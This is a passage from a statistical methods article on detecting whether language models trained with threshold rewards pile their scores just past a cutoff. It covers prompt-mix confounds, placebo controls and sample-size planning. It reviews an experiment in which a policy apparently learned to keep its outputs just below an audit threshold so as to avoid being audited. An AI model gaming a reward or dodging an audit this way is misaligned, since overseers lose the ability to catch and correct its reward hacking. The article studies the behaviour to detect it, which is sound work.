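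## Keeping the prompt mix constant

The double difference assumes that both checkpoints answered the same prompts. A developer who plans the test in advance can easily arrange this. But an analyst who works from training logs or conversations with users often has different prompts from before and after the threshold reward was introduced. If the later set has more prompts of a kind whose answers tend to score just above 0.70, the pile-up there grows even if the model would answer every prompt as before.

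### How a change of mix imitates pressure

The prompt mix is the share of each kind of prompt in the sample. If w_k is the share of kind k, and h_k(s) is the density of scores for answers to that kind, the density for the whole sample is a weighted sum:

$$h(s) = \sum_k w_k\, h_k(s)$$

The model and the judge determine the densities h_k, and the choice of prompts determines the weights w_k. A histogram shows only their weighted sum, so a change in the prompt mix can look like a change in the model.

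Suppose 12% of answers to maths problems and 4% of answers to requests for advice score in the target window, from 0.70 to 0.73. Before the threshold reward, 20% of the prompts are maths problems and the rest are requests for advice, so the window holds 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.6% of all answers. In the later sample, 35% are maths problems, and the window holds 6.8%. If the curve fitted to the neighbouring bins predicts 5.6% both times, the excess mass rises from zero to 21%.

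Suppose that, at a placebo cutoff of 0.60, 5% of the answers to each kind of prompt fall in the window. Every mix then gives 5%, so the excess there stays the same. The double difference, D, is 21 points even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

The fitted curve largely removes the effect of shifts in the prompt mix that also raise the neighbouring bins, as it does for a general rise in scores. Because the regression is linear in the counts, the expected count for the whole sample is the sum of the expected counts for each kind of prompt. The overall excess is therefore an average of the excesses for each kind, weighted by their expected counts, and a shift in the mix changes it only if those excesses differ. They would be equal if the judge rounded every kind of answer to 0.70 equally often, but would probably differ if it graded maths with a ten-item checklist and advice by general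 impression.

Changing a benchmark's mix of tasks can affect its published results. METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete, enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Its estimates for existing models changed, which METR attributes mainly to the new task set and to random variation between runs.

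### When a control cancels the shift

A placebo cutoff cancels the effect of a change in the prompt mix if its window gains the same proportion of answers as the target cutoff's window. In each row of this table, the mix moves from 20/80 to 35/65, and the curve again predicts the original share both times.

| Cutoff | Maths answers in window | Advice answers in window | All answers, before | All answers, after | Change | D with this placebo |
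|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 12% | 4% | 5.6% | 6.8% | +21% | |
| Placebo, equal shares | 5% | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 21 points |
| Placebo, same ratio as target | 6% | 2% | 2.8% | 3.4% | +21% | 0 points |
| Placebo, opposite ratio | 2% | 6% | 5.2% | 4.6% | −12% | 33 points |

If 6% of maths answers and 2% of advice answers land in the placebo window, the ratio is three to one, the same as at the target, and subtracting the placebo removes the false effect. If the shares are reversed, subtracting the placebo makes the error larger.

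An untargeted scorer grades the same answers, so its sample has the same shift in the mix. The shift cancels only if that scorer also puts about three times as large a share of maths answers in its window. A model trained with a smooth reward is a safer control if it answers the same later prompts, because the same judge then grades the same mix at the same cutoff.

Before trusting any control, an analyst can measure how much the change in prompt mix affects D. The analyst resamples the earlier checkpoint's answers to match the later mix, then computes D between the original sample and the resampled one. The same model wrote all of these answers, so any D larger than sampling noise is due to the mix alone. In the example, D would be 21 points with the placebo cutoff at 0.60.

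### Where the mix changes

Training itself often filters prompts. Since reinforcement learning favours answers with above-average rewards, a model usually learns nothing from a prompt whose answers all get the same reward. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, therefore introduced "dynamic sampling", which discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch is full. The number of prompts with only correct answers kept rising during training, so the filter removed more and more of them. According to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), this filtering biases training towards a narrow band of problems of medium difficulty. *Logics-STEM* (2026) uses a broader filter, which excludes prompts with an average score below 0.1 or above 0.95.

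These filters can discard most of what a model writes. In *Confucius3-Math* (2025), dynamic sampling generated up to three to nine times more samples per batch, and the system discarded many usable ones once the batch was full.

Under a threshold reward, a filter that drops prompts whose answers all pass or all fail creates a jump at the target cutoff by itself. Suppose the model writes eight independent answers to a hard prompt, and each has a 5% chance of reaching 0.70. A passing answer stays in the log if at least one of the other seven fails, which is almost certain. A failing answer stays only if at least one of the other seven passes, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The filtered log therefore keeps nearly all the answers above 0.70 but less than a third of those below it. For an easy prompt, where each answer has a 95% chance of passing, the filter has the opposite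 effect. Unused placebo cutoffs don't have this artefact, because the developer filtered only on 0.70. An analyst who wants to use training outputs needs the log from before the filter was applied.

Filtering also affects the model's behaviour. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard prompts, dynamic sampling strengthens the penalty for wrong answers much more than the reward for right ones, and gives this as the reason training becomes less efficient. Correcting the prompt mix doesn't remove this kind of effect, so a comparison run should use the same filter.

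Some developers deliberately change the prompt mix during training, using a curriculum that moves from easy prompts to hard ones. After release, users choose the prompts, and a chatbot's first users may ask for different things from later ones. Economists have met the same problem in surveys. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) gives the example of Hong's 2013 study of Napster, a music file-sharing service. Hong used spending surveys from 1996 to 2002, a period when early internet users tended to be younger, richer and more educated than later ones. An analyst who ignores this change may blame Napster for low spending by people who would never have paid much for music.

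Even when the prompts stay fixed, the set of prompts that receive scores can change, because some outputs can't be scored. A model may refuse to answer or reach a length limit before it finishes, or the grading program may fail to find the answer. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, possibly because the June version put extra quotation marks around the code. A scorer that skipped refusals and unreadable code would have graded a different selection of answers in June.

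In the invented example, suppose the analyst sends the same 200 maths problems and 800 requests for advice to both checkpoints, but the later checkpoint refuses half the requests for advice. Maths problems then make up a third of the graded answers, and the window's share rises from 5.6% to 6.7%, almost as much as when the prompts changed. Grading only the answers that a developer audited can cause a similar problem, because the share of answers audited may change. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, it rose from 5% to 8.2%.

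### Running the same prompts through both checkpoints

The strongest remedy is to have both checkpoints answer one fixed set of prompts, rather than rely on the logs. Wang and colleagues tracked rewards this way, having their models answer the same 500 held-out prompts every 10 training steps. However, they used training samples when they tested for a pile-up.

With 500 prompts and one answer to each, a window that holds 5.6% of the answers would contain only about 28, so the analyst needs more prompts or several answers to each. The prompts should come from the same source as the training prompts, because a model may show threshold pressure only on prompts like those it was rewarded on.

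The analyst should record every output without a score, such as a refusal or a cut-off answer, and remove its prompt from both samples. In the example, this leaves 200 maths problems and 400 requests for advice at each checkpoint, and the window's share is 6.7% both times. Removing these prompts fully corrects for refusals if they depend only on the prompt. If the model tends to refuse when its answer would have been poor, the remaining answers are still a selected group.

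A fixed set of prompts can also be a bad set. Chen and colleagues asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same 500 questions about whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The Fortune article *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…* (Confino, 2023) reported a fall from 98% to 2%.

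But all 500 numbers were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same models on 500 composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so that a model couldn't take a shortcut such as looking at the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime, and the June version almost always called it composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In most cases, none of the models checked for divisors.

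A model that calls 97.6% of numbers prime, regardless of whether they are, is right about 97.6% of primes and 2.4% of composites, so it scores 50% on an equal mix of the two. A model that calls 2.4% of numbers prime also scores 50%. GPT-4's behaviour had changed a great deal, but a balanced set of questions would have shown almost no change in accuracy. Similarly, the result of a threshold-pressure test on a fixed set applies only to that set's mix of prompts, so the excess for each kind of prompt is worth reporting alongside the total.

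### Comparing within prompts

An analyst can't rerun a checkpoint that the developer has deleted or won't share. If some prompts occur in both logs, the next best option is to keep only those prompts and give each the same weight in both samples. Training runs often repeat prompts. For example, Wang and colleagues used 64 prompts at each of 600 steps from a pool of 10,000, so each prompt came up nearly four times on average.

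Each prompt has only eight answers, too few to fit a separate curve for each prompt. But since the regression is linear in the counts, the analyst can weight the prompts, pool their answers and fit a single curve.

The prompts that appear in both logs may be unusual, so this comparison is weaker than a rerun. *LSPO* (2025), for example, filters prompts by accuracy and then selects among them by the length of the model's answers. Prompts that pass such a filter both early and late in training may be those whose answers changed least, in which case the test would understate the pressure.

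### Reweighting to the earlier mix

When the two samples share no prompts, the analyst can weight the later answers so that each kind of prompt counts as much as it did in the earlier sample. The weight is the earlier share divided by the later one, which is 20/35, or 0.57, for maths and 80/65, or 1.23, for advice. Of 10,000 later answers, 420 to maths problems and 260 to requests for advice fall in the target window. With the weights, they count as 240 and 320, or 560 in total. This returns the window's share to 5.6% and removes the false effect of 21 points.

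Lu and colleagues similarly allow a researcher to reweight the placebo density so that the placebo group has the same predetermined traits as the group facing the threshold, which makes the parallel-shape condition more credible. They match the traits in the range that the policy doesn't affect. For a language model, matching them over the whole sample is better because threshold pressure also changes which answers remain below 0.70.

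Economists who use difference-in-differences compare the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. When they survey different people before and after a policy, they commonly assume that both surveys sample the same population. Sant'Anna and Xu derive the error that results if this assumption is false, for a standard estimator that adjusts for people's traits but pools the data from both periods. This estimator gives the average effect for the treated people of both periods together, but the researcher wants the effect for those in the later period. The two averages are equal if the policy affects everyone equally.

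The same distinction matters for a model. Suppose threshold pressure adds 20 points of excess for maths prompts and 5 for advice prompts, and both kinds have the same expected count per prompt. The average effect is then 8 points for the earlier mix and about 10 for the later one. Both figures are correct, so the analyst has to say which mix the estimate describes.

A large change in composition can make an estimate badly wrong. Sant'Anna and Xu simulated one in which the true effect was 4.31. The pooled estimator was too high by 4.43 on average, and fewer than 1% of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Two common regressions that included the traits as control variables were too low by more than 10, which gave them the wrong sign on average. An estimator that Sant'Anna and Xu designed for changing composition was off by about 0.01, and its intervals had the intended coverage.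 Those intervals were more than a third wider because the estimator doesn't assume a constant composition.

Sant'Anna and Xu also propose a test that compares the pooled estimate with their own estimate. A large gap means the change in composition affects the result. They warn researchers not to use the test to decide which estimate to report, because doing so makes the usual significance tests unreliable. An analyst should likewise commit to reweighting before seeing how much difference it makes.

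Reweighting corrects only for traits the analyst has recorded. If the maths problems changed from arithmetic to proofs, weights for "maths" and "advice" won't correct for that. Weights also can't restore a kind of prompt that is missing altogether, for instance because a filter removed all the easy problems.

### Traits that training changes

The traits must be fixed before the model answers. Suitable traits include a prompt's subject, language, length and source, and its difficulty for the starting checkpoint. The later checkpoint's success rate on the prompt should not be used, because training has changed it.

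Training can change response length and format, which counts against choosing them even though they are easy to measure and affect many scorers' results. In one set of runs by Wang and colleagues, the average response grew from 218 to 847 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). In three series of public models they examined, the share of responses with structured formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points when developers began training on preferences.

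Reweighting by a trait of the answer, such as its length, can hide a real effect. Suppose the earlier numbers describe long and short answers instead of kinds of prompt. The judge puts 12% of long answers and 4% of short ones in the target window, and the threshold reward trains the model to write long answers 35% of the time, up from 20%. The window's share again rises from 5.6% to 6.8%, but here the threshold reward caused the whole increase. Reweighting to the earlier mix of lengths would remove the increase, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that the model had not adapted to the threshold. The counts are identical in both cases, so the analyst can only distinguish them by knowing whether the trait belongs to the prompt or to the answer.

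### Bounding the remaining bias

Some of the mix may still be unknown, but the analyst can work out how much difference it could make. Unscored outputs can matter a great deal because the window is narrow. Suppose 300 of 10,000 later outputs have no score, and the window holds 600 of the rest, as many as the curve predicts. If all 300 would have fallen in the window, the excess would be 50% instead of zero. A milder and more useful assumption is that an unscored output was at most twice as likely as a scored one to fall in the window. The 300 would then add at most about 37 outputs, or 6 percentage points of excess.

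If nobody recorded the mix, the analyst can calculate a breakdown value like the one Picchetti and colleagues suggest for other failed assumptions. With window shares of 12% and 4% and a placebo that doesn't respond to the mix, the share of maths problems would have to rise by nearly 6 percentage points to produce a D of 8 points. If the developer's records rule out a shift of more than 2 points, the mix can explain only about 3 of the 8. If the prompts came from users and nobody recorded what they asked about, a shift of 6 points is plausible, and the analyst should report a range that includes zero. Lu and colleagues likewise recommend that a researcher studying bunching at a single threshold without a credible placebo give bounds instead of a single figure.

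## Standard errors, sample size and the verdict

A model writes different answers each time it runs, so D would vary between measurements even with a perfect control and a constant prompt mix. In the invented example where D was 8 points, each of the four windows held only about 1,000 to 1,300 answers. Counting noise alone gives that D a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 6.5 points and a 95% interval from roughly −5 to 21, which is too wide to distinguish threshold pressure from chance. The rank test needs no standard error, but few analysts will have enough placebo cutoffs to use it.

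### What to resample

The bootstrap is the usual way to get a standard error for a complicated estimate. The analyst draws a new sample from the data with replacement, recomputes the estimate, repeats this a few thousand times and measures how much the results vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average score, but excess mass depends on a fitted curve, and its standard error has no simple formula.

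The analyst should draw prompts rather than individual answers, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other, and eight of them carry less information than eight answers to different prompts. If some prompts are related, the analyst should draw whole groups of them. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Near-copies of one exercise should also be treated as a group, as should translations of one question.

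Each round of the bootstrap then has four steps:

1. Draw as many prompts as the original sample had, with replacement.
2. For each drawn prompt, take all its answers from both checkpoints, with the grades from every scorer.
3. Refit the polynomial for every window.
4. Recompute the excess masses and D.

Refitting the curve in each resample matters because the expected count is an estimate, and reusing a single fit leaves its error out of the standard error. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño refitted the curve but kept its degree fixed, so their standard errors don't reflect the choice of degree or window. They reported the effect of those choices separately, by trying 80 combinations of settings. The surplus at the small-purchase threshold ranged from 42,447 to 58,917, a spread about eight times the standard error they got by resampling buyers.

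When two scorers are applied to the same answers, their errors are related, so each resampling draw must keep an answer's two scores together. Suppose each scorer's window holds 5,000 answers, and 1,000 of these are in both windows. Drawing an extra copy of a shared answer raises both counts equally, so the difference doesn't change. Only the 4,000 answers unique to each window add noise, and the standard error of the difference is √8,000/5,000, or 1.8%. Resampling the two scorers separately would give 2.0%. If the windows shared 4,000 answers, the correct figure would be 0.9%, but separate resampling would still give 2.0%.

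### One model or a training method

Resampling prompts is enough for a claim about one model. But the claim that threshold rewards cause pile-ups is about a training method, and another run of the same method might turn out differently. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make this distinction in *The MultiBERTs* for BERT, an early language model that they trained 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. Their "Multi-Bootstrap" resamples both training runs and test examples in every round. If each threshold run has a partner that started from the same checkpoint but had a smooth reward, the two should be resampled as a pair, which removes the variation they share.

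With very few runs, even this method is unreliable. When an analyst resamples three runs, one draw in nine repeats the same run three times, and the bootstrap tends to understate the variation. Suppose three runs give D values of 2, 4 and 9 points. The mean is 5 and its standard error is 2.1, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 gives an interval from 0.9 to 9.1. The correct multiplier for three observations is 4.3, which gives an interval from −4 to 14. Collecting more answers from the same three models would hardly narrow this interval. Similarly, an analyst with only one control run can't estimate how much control runs differ from each other.

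### How many outputs the test needs

Suppose the curve predicts 5,000 outputs in each of two windows, one at the target and one in the control, and the two samples are independent. A count of 5,000 typically varies by its square root, about 71, so each excess has a standard error of 1.4%. The difference between the two excesses has a standard error of 2.0%.

These figures assume that all outputs are independent. If there are m outputs per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two outputs to the same prompt in whether they fall in the window, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For eight outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, it is 3.1. With n expected outputs per window, the standard error of the difference is

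$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{n}}$$

which is 3.5% for n = 5,000. The smallest effect that such a test detects 80% of the time, at the two-sided 5% level, is 2.8 standard errors, or about 10%.

Wang and colleagues estimated a difference of 3.6%. If that were the true effect, a test with 5,000 outputs per window would detect it only about 18% of the time. A significant result would also exaggerate it, because an estimate has to reach 6.9% to be significant. For 80% power, the number of outputs per window must be

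$$n = \frac{2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.036^2} \approx 37{,}500$$

A one-sided test needs about 29,600 answers in the window. In the running example, the curve predicted that 600 of every 10,000 answers would fall in the window, so getting 37,500 there requires generating 625,000 answers to about 78,000 prompts. By comparison, one of Wang and colleagues' training runs generated 307,200 answers in total.

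The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, measured 0.258 for a yes-or-no outcome. With 20 outputs per prompt, its 2,400 outputs gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. For a narrow window, the correlation may be much lower. Suppose grades follow the bell curve used earlier, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the grades of two answers to the same prompt correlate at 0.3. The correlation in whether they fall between 0.70 and 0.73 is then only about 0.03, and the test needs about 15,000 outputs per window. But training can make a model's answers to a prompt nearly identical, which raises the correlation, so the analyst should measure it on the trained model too.

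Error in the fitted curve, by contrast, increases the number of outputs needed. Wang and colleagues fitted a degree-7 polynomial to 40 bins, leaving out the 5 in the window. With those settings and a flat distribution, the variance of the error in the predicted count is about 1.5 times that of the counting noise. This raises the requirement from 37,500 outputs per window to more than 90,000. A lower degree or a wider fitting range reduces this error but may worsen the fit.

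The double difference uses four windows instead of two. If all four are independent, the variance doubles, and detecting 3.6% takes about 75,000 outputs per window before allowing for the curve. Giving both checkpoints the same prompts can reduce this number. Miller shows that the variance of a difference falls when the same questions are hard for both models, and the same holds when the same prompts tend to produce outputs that score in the window. If prompts' tendencies correlate at 0.5 between the checkpoints, the test needs about 46,000 outputs per window.

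Adding prompts usually helps more than adding outputs per prompt. With one output per prompt, the two-window test needs about 12,100 outputs per window instead of 37,500, but in the running example that requires 202,000 different prompts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for shared prompts hardly changed the standard errors in data from Arena, a platform for comparing chatbots, because users there rarely repeat a prompt.

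Grading the same output many times is a poor substitute for grading new outputs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between a model's repeated ratings of one item, so ten ratings gave less information than two independent ones would.

### What to fix in advance

An analyst who chooses the settings after seeing the trained model's scores can find a pile-up, or lose one, without meaning to. Before looking at those scores, the analyst should write down:

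- the window and the bin width
- the degree of the polynomial and the range of scores it is fitted to
- the full list of controls, with the cutoff for each
- the smallest excess that would matter

The analyst can safely choose the settings using scores from before the threshold reward. They can also add an artificial pile-up to those scores, for instance by moving enough answers from just below 0.70 to create an excess of 5%, and check that the method recovers it.

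The smallest excess that matters depends on the purpose of the test. A developer checking whether scores near a pass mark are still trustworthy might tolerate an excess of 5%, while a researcher asking whether models respond to thresholds at all might care about 1%. This minimum determines the sample size. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) recommends reporting the smallest detectable effect rather than calculating power from the observed result, because power calculated that way adds no information beyond the p-value.

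Plans sometimes have to change. Wang and colleagues logged every change to theirs, noted which data they had seen at the time, and labelled analyses they added after seeing results as exploratory. Reporting results for other settings alongside the planned ones is also good practice. Bertanha and colleagues recommend comparing bunching estimates across all available methods, because researchers cannot tell from the data which assumption about the unseen distribution is right.

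### Why a non-significant placebo may not be clean

Suppose a placebo shows an excess of 1% with a standard error of 3.5%. The excess isn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −6% to 8%, so the result doesn't rule out an artefact twice as large as the 3.6% effect. If the placebo were judged only by significance, a smaller sample would make it look cleaner, because the standard error would be larger.

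The same applies to evaluations that find no harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so once in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely for the first model as for the second, so it barely distinguishes them.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The analyst first chooses a margin, such as 2 points either way, within which an artefact would be too small to affect the conclusion. The placebo counts as clean only if the data rule out anything larger. At the 5% level, this means its 90% interval must lie entirely inside the margin. Wang and colleagues set a similar rule when testing whether frequent mild audits work better than rare severe ones with the same expected fine. They measured the change in win rate with each tenfold increase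 in audit frequency, and decided beforehand that an interval inside ±0.03 would be consistent with no difference. The interval was 0.016 to 0.065, so the result didn't qualify.

Showing that a placebo is clean can take more data than detecting the effect. With eight outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, a placebo with no artefact needs about 66,000 expected outputs in its window to have an 80% chance of passing a 2-point margin. Many studies will have fewer, but they can still subtract the placebo's excess, whatever its value, because the standard error of the difference includes the placebo's uncertainty.

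Comparing significance levels without subtracting the placebo's excess from the target's is a mistake. If the target's excess is 8% and the placebo's is 3%, each with an independent standard error of 3.5%, only the target's is significant. But the difference is 5 percentage points with a standard error of 4.9, so the evidence that the target differs from the placebo is weak.

### Reading the pattern of results

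In the table, "excess" means that there has been a rise since the threshold reward began and that the interval for that rise excludes zero. "No excess" means that the estimate passed an equivalence test. A result that meets neither standard is inconclusive, and more data is needed.

| Pattern | Likeliest explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Excess at the target only | Threshold pressure, or an artefact specific to 0.70, such as a pass mark in the judge's instructions | Measure the excess at 0.70 in a run with a smooth reward |
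| Excess at the target and at placebo cutoffs | More rounding by the judge, a curve that fits a narrowed peak badly, or an undisclosed threshold at a placebo | Compute D, refit without the round scores, and search the training records for the placebo values |
| Excess at the target and under related scorers, but not under unrelated ones | Pressure that leaked through shared preferences, or an artefact that the related scorers share | Check whether the same answers fill both windows, then compare with a smooth-reward run |
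| Excess nowhere | No response to the threshold, or a response spread over all scores above it | Run the density test at 0.70 and compare the share of answers above it with a smooth-reward run |
| Controls that disagree | Chance, leakage into some controls, or controls that remove different artefacts | Estimate the differences between controls in one joint bootstrap and inspect each control's history before the reward |

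The third pattern is the hardest to interpret because leaked pressure and a shared artefact would both produce the same pile-up. If the excess under the related scorers also appears in the smooth-reward run, the threshold is not needed to explain it.

Some disagreement between controls is normal. If five independent controls have no artefact or leakage, there is still a 23% chance that at least one shows a significant excess at the 5% level. The analyst should report D for every control on the original list, including those that make the result look weaker. The analyst can drop a control for a documented reason, such as discovering that a developer had filtered data with it, but not because its result is inconvenient.

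### If the artefacts were unequal

Even a precise D depends on the assumption that the artefact changed equally at the target and in the control. Suppose a larger sample again gives a D of 8 points, with a standard error of 2.5 and an interval from 3.1 to 12.9. If the artefact's two changes could have differed by up to c points, the interval has to extend by c points at both ends.

| Largest difference between the artefacts' changes | Interval for threshold pressure |
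|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.1 to 12.9 |
| 1 point | 2.1 to 13.9 |
| 3 points | 0.1 to 15.9 |
| 4 points | −0.9 to 16.9 |

The conclusion that there was some pressure therefore holds for a difference of up to about 3 points. Ignoring noise would raise the breakdown value to 8 points and make the result look much more robust than it is. Whether 3 points is a lot depends on how much the gap between target and control moved between checkpoints before the threshold reward was introduced.

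Picchetti and colleagues add a second limit, which helps when the control is poor. Their version for deficits bounds how far the affected towns' own outcome could have moved without the reform. For a language model, the corresponding limit is how far the target's artefact could have changed by itself, c₁, while c₂ limits the difference between the target's change and the control's. In the example the target's excess rose by 9 points and D was 8, so, leaving noise aside, the pressure effect P satisfies

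$$\max(9-c_1,\; 8-c_2) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min(9+c_1,\; 8+c_2)$$

If earlier checkpoints suggest that c₁ is 3 and c₂ is 6, the control alone gives a range of 2 to 14 points, while the target's own history gives 6 to 12. A target with a stable history can thus be more informative than an erratic control. Noise also widens this range. Picchetti and colleagues warn that the ordinary bootstrap can fail here. It works if one of the two limits clearly determines each end of the range, but they recommend a modified bootstrap if the limits are nearly equal.

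## What has been found in language models

The only direct evidence from trained models is one experiment. Wang and colleagues looked for bunching in a model trained against an audit threshold. They estimated that the threshold raised the number of answers just inside it by 3.6%, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Some studies of coding agents concern a different threshold, the p-value of 0.05, which comes from scientific custom rather than a training reward.

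### An audit threshold

The policy was a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and its ordinary reward came from a reward model built on the same base. Wang and colleagues audited an answer when this reward model's score exceeded that of a second reward model, built on Llama, by more than the threshold mentioned under placebo cutoffs. At the start, 5% of answers exceeded that threshold.

An audit replaced the ordinary reward, z_p, with the gold reward, z_g, which is the average score from two larger reward models. It also imposed a fine if the ordinary reward was too far above the gold one. Writing ρ for the gap z_p − z_g and τ for the tolerated gap, an audited answer received

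$$R = z_g - 20\,\max(0,\ \rho-\tau)$$

The tolerance was the 90th percentile of the gap among the starting model's answers. If it were 0.8, an answer with an ordinary reward of 1.5 and a gold reward of 0.6 would exceed it, because the gap is 0.9. The answer would be fined 2 and receive 0.6 − 2 = −1.4 instead of 1.5. With a gold reward of 1.6, there would be no fine, and the audit would raise the reward from 1.5 to 1.6. The step at this threshold therefore varies from answer to answer, unlike the fixed step from 0 to 1 at 0.70 in the running example.

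The score in this test is the disagreement between the two reward models, and scores below the threshold are favoured. Reward models return continuous values, so a judge's tendency to give round numbers cannot explain a cluster of scores just below the threshold.

The test used the disagreement scores of all training samples after step 100, which came to 256,000 answers per run. Wang and colleagues sorted the scores within 1.0 of the threshold into bins of 0.05. They fitted a degree-7 polynomial to all the bins except the five in the window from 0.25 below the threshold up to the threshold. As a placebo, they repeated the calculation on a run with random audits, where the disagreement score did not affect which answers the audit caught.

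| | Excess mass in the window | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audits above the threshold | 3.7% | 0.1% to 7.5% |
| Random audits | 0.1% | −1.1% to 1.3% |
| Difference | 3.6% | −0.2% to 7.6% |

Wang and colleagues call the result "a first sign" that the policy learned to stay just below the threshold, and they note that the interval for the difference includes zero. Its width implies a standard error of about 2 points. A one-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.04, which would be stronger evidence if they had committed to that test beforehand. With so little power, the experiment could easily have missed or exaggerated an effect of this size.

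The interval for the difference may also be too narrow. Wang and colleagues resampled prompts, and random seeds where a condition had several. The threshold condition had three runs with different seeds, but Wang and colleagues describe the placebo as "a random-audit run", which suggests it had only one. If so, the placebo's interval leaves out any variation between runs, which would help explain why it is only a third as wide as the threshold condition's. Three runs are also too few for the bootstrap to measure that variation well.

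Two choices in the calculation affect the size of the estimate. The fitted curve uses the bins just above the threshold, which Kleven and Waseem would have excluded because movers leave too few observations there. That shortage would pull the curve down, probably inside the window too, and make the excess look too large. This could exaggerate a real response but not create one, since there is no shortage without movers. Pooling 500 training steps would understate the final size of a response that built up slowly. An excess that grew steadily from zero at step 100 to 7.4% at step 600 would average 3.7%. Separate estimates for each hundred steps would show whether the excess grew under the threshold rule and stayed flat under random audits, though each would be noisier than the pooled figure.

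### The strength of a run without the threshold

The random-audit run is an example of the third control, a comparison run that was never subject to the threshold. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, drew prompts from the same pool of 10,000 and used the same reward models, so a cluster of similar prompts or a quirk of either reward model could produce a lump at the same score in both. Placebo cutoffs can't provide this comparison at the threshold itself, because they test other scores.

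With a shared starting point, the difference between the runs can also be computed without the earlier checkpoint, because both runs start with the same excess and it cancels. Only changes during training can bias the result.

Those changes are the weakness of this particular comparison, because the two audit rules differ in more than the threshold. Wang and colleagues trained models with random audits at rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, and set the fine so that the rate times the fine was always 1. At an audit rate of p, an answer's average reward is then

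$$\bar R = z_p - p\,\rho - \max(0,\ \rho-\tau)$$

An answer with too large a gap loses reward on average, regardless of how much the two reward models disagree about it. Under the threshold rule, the same answer receives no penalty if the disagreement is below the threshold and the full penalty if it is above.

Training under different audit rules produced different models. By the end of training, 21% of the rise in ordinary reward had no matching rise in gold reward under random audits at the 5% rate, compared with 5% under the threshold rule. The share audited under the threshold rule also rose from 5% to 8.2%, because training widened the disagreement between the reward models. If the disagreement followed a bell curve with an unchanged mean, its spread would have to grow by 18% to produce that rise. The threshold would then go from 1.64 to 1.39 standard deviations above the mean, where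 the curve has a different slope and curvature.

The placebo's excess of 0.1% shows that the polynomial fits well around the threshold in the random-audit run, but it may fit the other distribution less well. Wang and colleagues plot both histograms but don't report what share of the placebo's answers lay beyond the threshold, which would be a simple check on how far the two distributions had diverged.

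A larger share of answers crossed the threshold and was audited than at the start, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy did not escape audits on a large scale. They interpret the pile-up as, at most, a response confined to scores near the threshold.

A closer comparison run would still concentrate audits on answers with high disagreement but remove the sudden jump in audit probability at the threshold. The probability could instead rise gradually with the disagreement score, from near zero well below the old threshold to near one well above it. Training would still favour lower disagreement, but would give no special advantage to scores just below one particular value.

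### The most useful missing measurement

Wang and colleagues report the test at only one cutoff, with one window and one scorer. They do not report excess mass for the starting checkpoint or for a withheld scorer.

Testing other cutoffs would help most, because it directly addresses the drift between the two runs and needs only the scores already logged. An analyst could compute the excess at several unused cutoffs in both runs, leaving the bins around the real threshold out of every fit, and subtract one run's excess from the other's. If these differences ranged from −4 to 4 points, a difference of 3.6 at the real threshold would be unremarkable. If they all stayed within a point of zero, a badly fitting curve would be an unlikely explanation for the 3.6-point difference. Reducing the sampling error would still require more runs.

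An estimate from the starting checkpoint would show how large the original artefact was, but it wouldn't change the difference between the runs. Trying other windows would show how much the 3.6% depends on the choice of 0.25, but a curve that fits badly near the threshold could produce a surplus in every window.

Wang and colleagues had also trained reward models on a third base, OLMo. These supplied no reward in these runs, so they could serve as something close to an untargeted scorer. Subtracting an OLMo score from the Qwen score gives a second disagreement measure, with its own cutoff at the starting model's 95th percentile. If all three reward models correlate equally with one another, the two disagreement measures correlate at 0.5, which leaks very little pressure in the simple leakage model. However, the OLMo models were trained on the same gold labels, so they don't meet the strict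 definition of a withheld scorer.

### P-values just below 0.05

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers in many scientific fields call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, which gives them a reason to try different analyses until one passes (p-hacking). Language models that write and run their own code (coding agents) now carry out statistical analyses too.

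These studies involve a looser form of threshold pressure, because the incentive comes from the user's request and perhaps from patterns in the model's training text. No known training step introduced a threshold reward, so an analyst can't compare checkpoints from before and after it and has to find a control in the data or the instructions.

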